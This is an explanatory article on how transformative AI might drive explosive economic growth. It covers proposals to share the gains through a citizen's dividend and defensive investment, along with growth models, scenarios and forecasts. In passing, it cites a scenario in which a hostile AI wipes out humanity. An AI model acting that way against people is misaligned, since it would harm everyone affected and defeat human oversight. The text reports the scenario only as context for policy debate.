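# Sharing the gains of explosive AI growth: a citizen's dividend and defensive investment

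## What is proposed and the economics it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots may come to do most of the work people now do for pay. In economic models of that case, total output typically grows much faster, while wages become a small share of income. The same technology could also give more people new means of attack. Economists, forecasters and a few politicians have proposed two policies in response. A citizen's dividend would pay part of the new income to everyone in equal cash amounts, whether or not they have a job. Defensive investment would spend another part on making attacks, accidents and disasters less harmful.

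The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in July 2026 under the subtitle "Plan A", gives the most detailed picture of a citizen's dividend and defensive investment at work. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, discussed these figures in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects people in that world to be materially well off, because goods are cheap and the dividend replaces their pay, but also to find the pace of change "bewildering and scary".

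Growth on this scale creates dangers of its own. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the scenario, gives two examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Someone could turn the biology that cures cancer into a weapon. A gap in growth rates could also upset the balance between countries. If the US grew at 150 percent a year and China at 100, the US economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years.

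### Output and how fast it doubles

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage change from the previous year, adjusted for changes in prices. Rich countries normally grow by about 2 percent a year, and even 3.5 percent is rare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, which checks the futurist Ray Kurzweil's growth forecasts against some two decades of US data, found only two years with growth above 3.5 percent. These were 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, in the rebound from the COVID-19 recession.

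The doubling time is the number of years an economy takes to double its output at a given growth rate. The rule of 70 approximates it by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent. The exact formula is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a fraction (0.02 for 2 percent) and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, and ln(1 + g) is close to g when g is small, the doubling time is then close to 0.7 / g.

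| Growth per year | Doubling time by the rule of 70 | Exact doubling time | Output after ten years, from a start of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 35.0 years | 122 |
| 15 percent | 4.7 years | 5.0 years | 405 |
| 70 percent | 1 year | 1.3 years | about 20,000 |

At 70 percent a year, the rule underestimates the doubling time by almost four months, but this error is small compared with the differences in the last column. Ten years of growth at 2 percent make a country about a fifth richer, while growth at 70 percent multiplies its output by 200 over the same period. In a footnote to Plan A, the AI Futures Project has world output growing roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. Explosive growth usually means growth of 30 percent a year or more, which doubles output in under three years.

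### Who receives the income

Whatever an economy produces becomes somebody's income. The labour share is the part that goes to workers as pay, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. A common round figure for rich countries is 60 percent for labour and 40 percent for capital.

For a long time both the growth rate and this split held fairly steady. Transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would probably end that. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the models of AI and growth, count AI as transformative if it upsets the steady growth rate, the steady labour share, or both. They describe machines building and running more machines even if the number of workers doesn't grow, which typically speeds up growth and lowers the labour share. The Yale economist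 Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers the limiting case, where computing power can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of GDP tends to zero.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output becomes tiny. If output grew 200-fold while the total wage bill doubled, workers would earn twice as much as before, but the labour share would fall from 60 percent to 0.6 percent. The dividend proposals are aimed at the other 99.4 percent of output.

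Some of what owners receive is economic rent, which is income from owning something scarce, above what it takes to bring that thing into use. Suppose an owner would lease out a city plot for as little as $1,000 a year, but gets $5,000 because no other plot has the same location. The extra $4,000 is economic rent. A government could tax away most of it and the owner would still lease out the plot, which is why economic rent is attractive to tax.

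*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) applies this to AI by calculating how much more productive than earlier automation AI must be before its rents can pay for a basic income. That threshold is lower when a few firms control most advanced systems, because they earn larger rents, and higher when price competition reduces those rents. It also falls if the government captures more of the profits. A large dividend is therefore hard to combine with a competitive industry, because competition passes the gains on as low prices and leaves less for the government to collect. A concentrated industry leaves more to collect, but its firms may be powerful enough to resist. Plan A in effect avoids this problem by having many companies compete while governments cap the number of new chips and robots, so that the scarcity earns money for the state.

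### Dividend, basic income and basic capital

Three schemes for sharing the gains are easy to confuse, because each gives something to everyone with no test of need or work.

| Scheme | What each person receives | Who controls the income-earning assets | What it rises and falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Regular cash, in an amount that the law fixes | Private owners, under laws and taxes that citizens shape by voting | The legislature's decisions, whatever the source of funds |
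| Citizen's dividend | An equal cash share of income from common wealth | The state, if a public fund owns the source; otherwise private owners, who pay to use it | The income from that source |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Shares or other assets in the person's own name | The person, as far as the shares carry votes | The profits and market value of the assets |

A basic income and a dividend may pay similar amounts in a slow economy but very different amounts in a fast-growing one. A basic income that starts at a fifth of average income and then rises only with prices would be worth 16 percent of average income after ten years of 2 percent annual growth per head, but only 0.1 percent after ten years of 70 percent growth. A dividend defined as a fifth of output per head would still be a fifth in either case, though its recipients bear the risk that the payment falls when its source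 does. A legislature can tie a basic income to GDP, in which case the remaining difference is the reason for payment, since people receive a dividend as part-owners of something.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider control the most important difference between a basic income, a public wealth fund and basic capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human work; they include robotics.) Under a basic income, they write, citizens influence companies only as voters, through regulation and tax. A public wealth fund gives them some further control, because the state becomes a shareholder and can collect its dividends wherever a company does business or moves to. Basic capital gives the votes and dividends directly to citizens. Trammell and Ho also sketch a version with "kill switches", which would let each citizen shut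 down a particular piece of equipment, much as workers can now withhold their labour. They do not treat the ranking as strict, because a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more say than millions of scattered small shareholdings would. A citizen's dividend gives people about as much control as a basic income if taxes or fees pay for it, and somewhat more if it comes from a fund, as Alaska's oil dividend does.

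Trammell and Ho offer three reasons to give people capital rather than cash they could use to buy shares themselves. People may save too little, because they grew up in a world where they could live off their work. Concentrated ownership may harm everyone else, for instance by giving the richest undue political influence. And a large fund may invest more cheaply than a small saver, or get into private companies that small savers cannot reach. The usual argument for cash is that people know their own needs. Basic capital also needs restrictions on selling if it is to last, because some recipients will otherwise sell it immediately.

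### From Paine's land to AI

The argument that a dividend is a right goes back at least to Thomas Paine's 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*. Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Cultivation then made land perhaps ten times as valuable, and the cultivators deserved the value they had added. But the improvement couldn't be separated from the land, so landowners ended up with both, and everyone else lost an inheritance without compensation. Paine concluded that every owner of cultivated land owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself, which no one made.

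Paine wanted a national fund, financed by this rent, to pay each person £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich and poor would both receive the money because both had lost the same inheritance; it was "a right, and not a charity". Paine proposed collecting the rent when owners died, which was when he thought they would miss it least. He took the prime minister's estimate of England's capital, £1,300 million, and assumed that all of it was inherited once every thirty years, or about £43 million a year. Taking a tenth of what went to direct heirs and a fifth of what went to others would raise nearly £5.7 million a year.

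By the definitions above, Paine's plan is a hybrid. The £15 resembles basic capital, a stake for starting adult life, and the £10 is a fixed pension that does not rise with the nation's wealth. Later writers mainly adopted his justification. In the late nineteenth century, Henry George's followers built a popular movement around taxing the rental value of land, and some of their successors proposed paying out the surplus to everyone as a basic income.

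Paine's argument rests on the fact that no one made the earth. It is hard to extend to AI, which people did make, because he was firm that an improvement belongs to the improver. On his terms, a dividend has to draw on AI wealth that its owners did not create. This could include the land and minerals under the data centres, the centuries of human writing that the models learned from, and any scarcity that a government creates by limiting chips. Another of Paine's principles is easier to apply. He held that nobody should be worse off for being born after civilisation began than they would have been before it, and one can likewise say that nobody should be worse off for being born into an economy that no longer needs their labour.

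Recent proposals rely more on the second idea than on the first. Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) predicts that AI will make some people very rich and many workers largely unnecessary, and argues for an "AI dividend" paid from the resulting wealth. In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the US House of Representatives in New York, added a plan of the same name to his campaign in response to possible large-scale job losses. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), political groups funded by technology interests were spending heavily to defeat him at the time.

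### Spending on protection

Defensive investment is spending on technology and institutions that limit the harm from attacks, accidents and disasters without adding comparable means of attack. A sprinkler system, for example, limits the damage from a fire no matter who started it, and cannot be used to start one.

Clean indoor air is a good example. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a hostile AI wipes out humanity. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and promotes defensive technology under the name d/acc, points out that better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can greatly reduce the spread of airborne disease. Nobody has to identify the virus first or persuade people to change their behaviour, and the equipment works on seasonal influenza as well as on an engineered germ.

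Defensive investment here covers things like air filters, which threaten no one, and excludes military spending. An army may buy a missile purely for defence, but the missile can also strike a city, which gives a rival reason to buy missiles of its own.

### Why Plan A joins the two

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, is a year-by-year story in which the US and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the document "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and the authors put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 percent. But they do predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan, so the 85 percent growth and the 8 percent employment are conditional forecasts that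 can be disputed separately. In his review of the debate, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the economics too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. He also reports a complaint from Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan, that readers cannot easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. In the story, the US government pays out most of its fees from compute and robot permits as a dividend, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, and a small fraction of the growth goes to defence. Kokotajlo presents the dividend as part of the answer to job loss and defensive investment as the main answer to terrorists with AI, though he admits the second answer is not very satisfying.

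Both policies draw on the same new output, so in principle they compete. Athens faced this choice in 483 BC, after miners at Laurium struck a rich seam of silver. Aristides proposed sharing the profit among the citizens, but Themistocles persuaded the city to spend it on warships. Growth of the kind in Plan A would make the choice much easier, because one percent of an economy that has grown 200-fold is twice the size of the original economy.

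The dividend and defensive investment also support each other. Defensive investment could protect the production that funds dividends from threats such as an engineered pandemic. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) argues that a dividend of $45,000 a person in 2032 would ease some of the political risks of the plan, under which the public would have to accept strict limits on AI for a decade. If the boom fails to come, a dividend tied to AI income would stay small, whereas Buterin considers the defensive work worth doing whether superintelligence is close or AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

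## How AI could make output grow explosively

Besides letting machines build and run more machines, AI could speed up growth by taking over research, so production methods improve faster. In growth models, machines that build more machines almost always bring very fast growth, but automated research alone might not.

### Machines that build more machines

A short formula describes how output feeds back into capacity. Suppose an economy has a stock of capital K, meaning its machines, buildings and equipment. Each unit of capital yields A units of output a year, people invest a share s of that output in new capital, and a share δ (delta) of the existing capital wears out. The stock then grows by sAK − δK in a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate, which is also the growth rate of output as long as A stays the same:

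g = sA − δ

Rich countries today invest about a fifth of their output (s = 0.2). Three dollars of capital yield about one dollar of output a year (A = 0.33), and roughly 5 percent of capital wears out each year (δ = 0.05). The formula gives growth of 1.7 percent, close to the normal 2 percent.

An A of 1 means that capital produces its own value in a year. Investing more would not speed up today's economy for long, because A would fall. A building firm with one excavator and one driver gains little from a second excavator. If it keeps adding machines but no workers, the output they add eventually only just covers the cost of replacing those that wear out. But if the driver is also a machine, the firm can buy excavators and drivers together, and A need not fall. A could rise a lot if robots could quickly build more robots.

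| Case, with 5 percent wear | Share invested (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rough values | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.7 percent | 42 years |
| More investment, A unchanged | 0.5 | 0.33 | 11.7 percent | 6.3 years |
| Fast-reproducing robots, investment unchanged | 0.2 | 1 | 15 percent | 5.0 years |
| Fast-reproducing robots and more investment | 0.5 | 1 | 45 percent | 1.9 years |

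Neither change alone is enough for explosive growth. With A at 1, growth exceeds the usual threshold of 30 percent a year once people invest more than 35 percent of output.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret A in a fully automated economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth is fast but steady if A stays fixed, and it accelerates if better designs keep raising A. With half of output invested, raising A from 1 to 1.5 lifts growth from 45 to 70 percent. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, they find that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, even if people save less as they get richer. They also point out that this kind of growth doesn't strictly need a breakthrough in AI, because if machines that do all work can be built at some cost, however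 high, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) is one attempt to estimate from data whether A could get near 1. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He replaced workers with robots and chips, kept the production methods of 2017, and calculated that physical output would double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Doubling every 20 months is growth of about 52 percent a year, close to the 45 percent in the table.

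Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Factories and power stations take much longer to pay for themselves, so they determine how fast output can grow. A tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips therefore barely changes Binder's result. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years.

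Today's economy couldn't grow at that rate immediately, because it makes mostly consumer goods and services and few of the machine tools that robot factories would need. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again. In the meantime, investors would bid up the prices of machinery and construction, and factories might hire more people than before.

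### AI that does research

Better technology lets the same workers and machines produce more. Economists often describe its progress with an idea-production equation, in which T is the level of technology, R the amount of research effort and c a constant:

growth rate of T = c × R^λ / T^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort helps. It is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

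With human researchers, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows too. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for this ratio, taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year for technology to grow by 1 percent.

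If computers do the research, the amount of research, R, depends on how many computers the economy can afford. Better technology raises output, which pays for more computers, which do more research. If production still needs people, the number of computers rises in proportion to the level of technology, T, so the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to T^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

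Suppose λ is 1 and technology doubles, which also doubles research effort. If β is 3, as the estimate of one third implies, ideas become eight times as hard to find, so technology grows at a quarter of its earlier rate. If β is 0.2, ideas become only 15 percent harder to find, and the growth rate rises by 74 percent.

Both values have some support. The first is an estimate for the whole economy, while Trammell and Korinek derive a value close to the second from the history of computer chips, assuming that chipmakers did not benefit from research in other industries. They also put λ/β above 1 for AI software. Automated research could therefore make AI improve explosively without doing the same for agriculture or construction.

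The condition becomes easier to meet as machines take over production as well. In a simple model with both kinds of automation, growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1 − α, where α is capital's share of output. The estimated λ/β of one third is enough once α passes two thirds, and any positive λ/β is enough if production is fully automated.

Even if growth eventually faded, automating research could bring a period of very fast progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

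However, more researchers would not help if the experiments have to happen one after another. Fewer companies would also find research worth paying for if progress became too fast, because a company profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. In some growth models, automating research leaves the growth rate unchanged for this reason.

### Output that depends on computing power

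In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) treats computing power, together with the energy and machinery it controls, as the input that replaces workers. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while literature and hospitality are probably supplementary.

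As computing power becomes abundant, it takes over all the bottleneck work. Restrepo shows that output then becomes linear in compute. In the simplest case, output equals a constant times (Q + H), where Q is the total amount of compute and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work. Once Q is much larger than H, doubling the compute almost doubles output, so the economy grows about as fast as its computing power.

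Restrepo leaves open how fast that is. If output doubled every ten months, as the capacity of Nvidia chips has been doing, it would grow by 130 percent a year. But chip capacity has grown that fast from a small base. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at less than 2 percent of GDP, and compute cannot forever outgrow the economy that pays for it. Because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, a richer economy in his model does not build chips any faster. That helps explain why automated science leads to sustained growth in his model but no runaway acceleration.

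*GATE* (2025), a simulator from the research group Epoch AI, adds the missing feedback from output to AI investment. It has three linked parts. Spending on chips and better algorithms raises the amount of effective compute. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for them. Those workers add to output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research. Expanding quickly costs extra in the model. Users can also add a fixed resource, such as land, or make investors unsure how much compute automation will take. Unsure investors spend less, which slows the whole cycle.

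The growth rates *GATE* produces depend on the values a user enters, so it is better for comparing assumptions than for forecasting. It also leaves out shortages of training data and technological progress unrelated to AI.

### What scenarios and forecasts expect

The models above mostly describe economies in which machines can do nearly everything. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper for the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) look at how far AI might get by 2030 if it affects only cognitive work. They estimate the productivity gain by multiplying labour's share of income (0.6) by the share of tasks within AI's reach, the share of that work actually done with AI, and the gain from each use.

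| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| All work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35 percent | 57 percent | More than double |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
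| Annual GDP growth | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

In the extreme scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent, where 0.8 is the gain expressed as a logarithm. The exact figure is 13.4 percent. The rest of the rise in GDP comes from extra investment, which leaves the capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI.

Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because physical tasks slow research and new ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a likely lower bound because they leave out the possibility that new ideas lead to further automation.

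The 15 percent growth rate is half the usual threshold for explosive growth, and it applies to an economy in the middle of a transition. In the model, AI's reach and use both follow S-shaped curves towards a ceiling. Growth would therefore probably slow once AI did most cognitive work, unless robots or faster research sustained it. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults. Putting the median answers into the model produces results close to the substantial scenario.

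In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the US policy institute RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios. In one, AI tools only assist people. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and more computing power means more agents. Across 1,000 runs with different assumptions, growth averaged 2.0 percent a year with tools and 5.8 percent with agents. The economy with agents ended up 3.55 times as large on average.

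A minority of very fast runs pull these averages up. Median growth with agents was 4.6 percent, and 20 years at that rate would make an economy only about 1.65 times as large as one growing at 2 percent. Much depends on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, a number that Sytsma classes as highly speculative and lets vary a thousandfold. In 2 percent of the runs, with inefficient agents and little compute, the economy with tools did slightly better.

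Forecasters expect even less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year. In a rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory, the experts expected growth of around 4 percent, and the economists among them expected 3.5 percent.

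Karger and colleagues find that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how good AI will get. The average economist put the chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. The literature they review is just as divided. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can broadly replace human labour.

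### Bottlenecks and replies

Economists who expected modest growth cited slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks, policy responses, an ageing population and the record of earlier technologies. Some of these could limit growth permanently, while others would only delay it.

**Tasks that resist automation.** If machines do 95 percent of the work but every product still needs people for the other 5 percent, output can grow only as far as people can supply their part. Binder replies that workers freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which leaves room for 20-fold growth, and that engineers will probably have automated those tasks too by then. The reply is good when the human part is small, but output could grow only fourfold if people had to do a quarter of the work, and could only double if they had to do half. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues,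 people do 70 percent of the work without AI in 2030. Workers would also need to be able to learn the remaining jobs.

Restrepo replies more generally that a task that holds back growth becomes more valuable over time, until eventually it is worth using almost any amount of computing power to automate it. This assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work, including a therapist's. People may still want a babysitter or singer to be human, whatever machines can do. Binder accepts this but points out that it would not stop factories from multiplying.

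GDP could still grow much more slowly than physical output. When machines make goods very cheap, people may spend most of their money on services only humans provide. If manufactured goods took 20 percent of spending and doubled in a year, while human services took the other 80 percent and did not grow, measured growth would be only about 20 percent. Binder deliberately makes no GDP forecast, so his annual doubling can't be compared directly with the economists' 3.5 percent.

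**Land, energy and minerals.** Even if robots can build more robots, the supply of land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed resource in one version of their model. In that version, the growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs whose supply can't be increased. Today those inputs are labour and land, which together receive about two thirds of income, so 1 percent progress gives 1.5 percent growth. If labour were fully automated, only natural resources would remain. They receive about 5 percent of income, so the same progress would give 20 percent growth.

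This calculation assumes that the resource share stays near 5 percent. If producers could not find substitutes as land or energy became scarce, the share would rise and growth would eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far off, partly because sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. But energy use would grow 5,000-fold after only a little more than twelve doublings. That would take more than four centuries if it doubled every 35 years, but about twelve years if it doubled every year. Natural limits would therefore allow an explosion to start, but perhaps not to last much longer than a decade without large gains in energy efficiency.

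Some resources would run short sooner than others. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years instead of every year. Minerals matter less, since mining is only about 1 percent of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Sytsma's model has no energy limit, which makes its fastest runs less credible.

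Even very useful technologies can take decades to spread, because companies have to reorganise around them. Binder thinks this would delay explosive growth by a few years at most. In his view, adopting AI workers would be more like hiring skilled employees than like adopting the railways, and people have already taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet.

How much a delay matters depends on where the growth comes from. If machines can reproduce themselves, growth takes off later but is just as fast. If AI instead brings a single large gain in productivity, spreading it over more years means growth never reaches the same peak. The 32 percent gain in the extreme scenario would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth if it took 20 years to arrive. The second case is the more serious version of the objection, since nobody has yet built machines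 that can reproduce without human labour.

Governments could try to limit growth by refusing permits for robot factories or reserving certain jobs for people. Binder agrees that such rules would slow growth but doubts they would stop it. He expects that a US state that banned the robots would lose business to its neighbours, and that a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals in industry and military power. This is a prediction about politics, so it can't be settled with input-output tables. Plan A depends on the opposite prediction, that the US and China can agree on limits and enforce them, which would give them some control over growth.

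### Measured effects so far

AI has already changed what companies invest in. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He pointed out that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, so the economy would not necessarily have stood still.

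*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. Building data centres raised GDP by an estimated 0.3 percent, a small effect mainly because most of the equipment comes from abroad. The estimate rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom. Both figures refer to the level of GDP, not to its annual growth rate.

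Trade figures support the point about imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that, in revised data for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted from it. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than 0.3 percent.

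His estimate covers only the spending, not any gains in workers' productivity from AI, which he thinks are starting to appear but calls "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity so far, and they attribute its recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Many people use AI, but for little of their work. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 37 percent of US workers were using generative AI by August 2025, while Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

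If self-building machines were about to cause explosive growth, capital's share of income and the share of investment going into computers and robots should be climbing steeply. Trammell and Korinek report that tests of this kind, updated to 2025, showed little sign of it, including in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. An acceleration that began with automated research would be harder to see coming, because AI could improve very quickly inside a few companies before it had much effect on GDP.

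## How the gains would divide between workers and owners without new policy

Faster growth does not guarantee higher wages. What workers receive in total is labour's share of income multiplied by output:

total pay = labour share × output

Total pay falls whenever the labour share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. If output rises tenfold, the labour share can drop from 60 to 6 percent without reducing total pay. At 5 percent, workers as a group earn about 17 percent less than before.

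| | Output | Labour share | Total pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60 percent | 60 | 40 |
| Tenfold output | 1,000 | 5 percent | 50 | 950 |
| Extreme scenario for 2030 | 132.4 | 45.2 percent | 59.8 | 72.6 |

The last row comes from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI does roughly half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but the labour share is about a quarter smaller, so workers' total income is about the same. Almost all of the gain goes to owners, whose income is 81 percent higher.

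In this scenario, the wage in cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) is 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and nearly 18 percent of these workers are unemployed. The wage in other jobs, such as construction, is 34 percent higher because labour there becomes comparatively scarce. The average wage of people in work rises by almost 10 percent, but total pay doesn't, because overall unemployment is about 12 percent instead of just under 4. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' losses and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead.

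These wage figures depend heavily on how easily investors can add capital. Korinek and colleagues express this as the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1 percent. They have no direct measurement of this percentage, so they ran the extreme scenario with several values.

| Growth of capital per 1 percent rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI | Net return to capital | Labour share |
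|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 21.3 percent higher | 9.2 percent lower | 10.3 percent | 41.2 percent |
| 3 percent (main case) | 32.4 percent higher | 9.7 percent higher | 8.3 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Unlimited | 43.3 percent higher | 30.1 percent higher | 6.5 percent | 49.1 percent |

Owners can charge more for their machines when it is hard to build more. If anyone can build more at the old cost, competition keeps the owners' return at its normal 6.5 percent and the productivity gain goes to wages, although labour's share of income still falls.

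Workers fare worst when capital is hard to add and AI takes over a lot of work without doing it much more cheaply. In one such case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers lose income worth 4.3 percent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would then use up 84 percent of the gain.

### Substitutes and complements

A machine is a substitute for workers if it does their job, and a complement if it makes their work more valuable. Translation software can replace a translator and help an exporter's sales staff deal with customers in more countries.

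The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between labour and machines when their relative cost changes. Adding machines raises labour's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at no more than 1. AI that could do most jobs would raise it.

Wages could still rise for a long time. In Trammell and Korinek's basic model, if only machines improve, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power of 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold rise in output makes wages ten times as high, while the labour share falls from 60 to 6 percent. Wages stop rising only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills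 as the existing workforce, wages return to their old level once there are enough tools and buildings for everyone. If their skills differ, wages may fall in the jobs the newcomers do best, but the existing workers' total pay rises.

For total pay to fall, as in the tenfold example, robots must also take something that workers need, such as investment. If robots become more profitable, investors may buy them instead of the equipment that people work with, and worse-equipped workers produce less. In Trammell and Korinek's version of this, if equipment earns a third of the income in businesses that employ people, making robots four times as efficient would halve wages unless those businesses also became more productive.

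Robots also need land. A robot factory may outbid a workshop for its site, which lowers what the workshop can pay its workers. But if land receives 5 percent of income, more productive robots push wages down in this model only if the elasticity of substitution between robots and people exceeds 20, which would make them almost perfect substitutes.

Wages may also rise at first and fall later. As machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, where plentiful machines make their work more valuable. This advantage disappears once machines can do those tasks too. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise a robust result, but think today's data are not enough to determine how high wages would end up. Rising pay in the first years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about pay after full automation.

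### Wages set by the cost of compute

Restrepo derives the wage in an economy where computers can do all work. There, a worker is worth the computing power that an employer saves by hiring a person:

wage = price of a unit of compute × units needed to do the worker's job

Suppose AI can do an hour's worth of a bookkeeper's work with $12 of compute, including energy and equipment. No employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $12 an hour, and competition between employers would keep the wage close to that. Once the price of compute has settled, doubling the number of computers roughly doubles GDP but leaves the bookkeeper's wage at about $12.

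This also puts a ceiling on the labour share. If Q is total compute and H is the amount needed to replace everyone's work, labour can receive at most H / (Q + H) of income. The ceiling is 50 percent when Q equals H, 5 percent when Q is 19 times H, and approaches zero as Q grows further. Going from 50 to 5 percent takes a little over four doublings of compute.

The world is still far from the start of that process. Even if software were as efficient as the brain, current Nvidia chips could run only 10 million virtual researchers, compared with a human workforce of billions. If that number doubled every ten months, it would pass one billion in about five and a half years.

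Restrepo also shows that total wages in this economy are at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce exactly as they used to and earn their old wages. A competitive economy must therefore pay them at least that much to work outside the zone.

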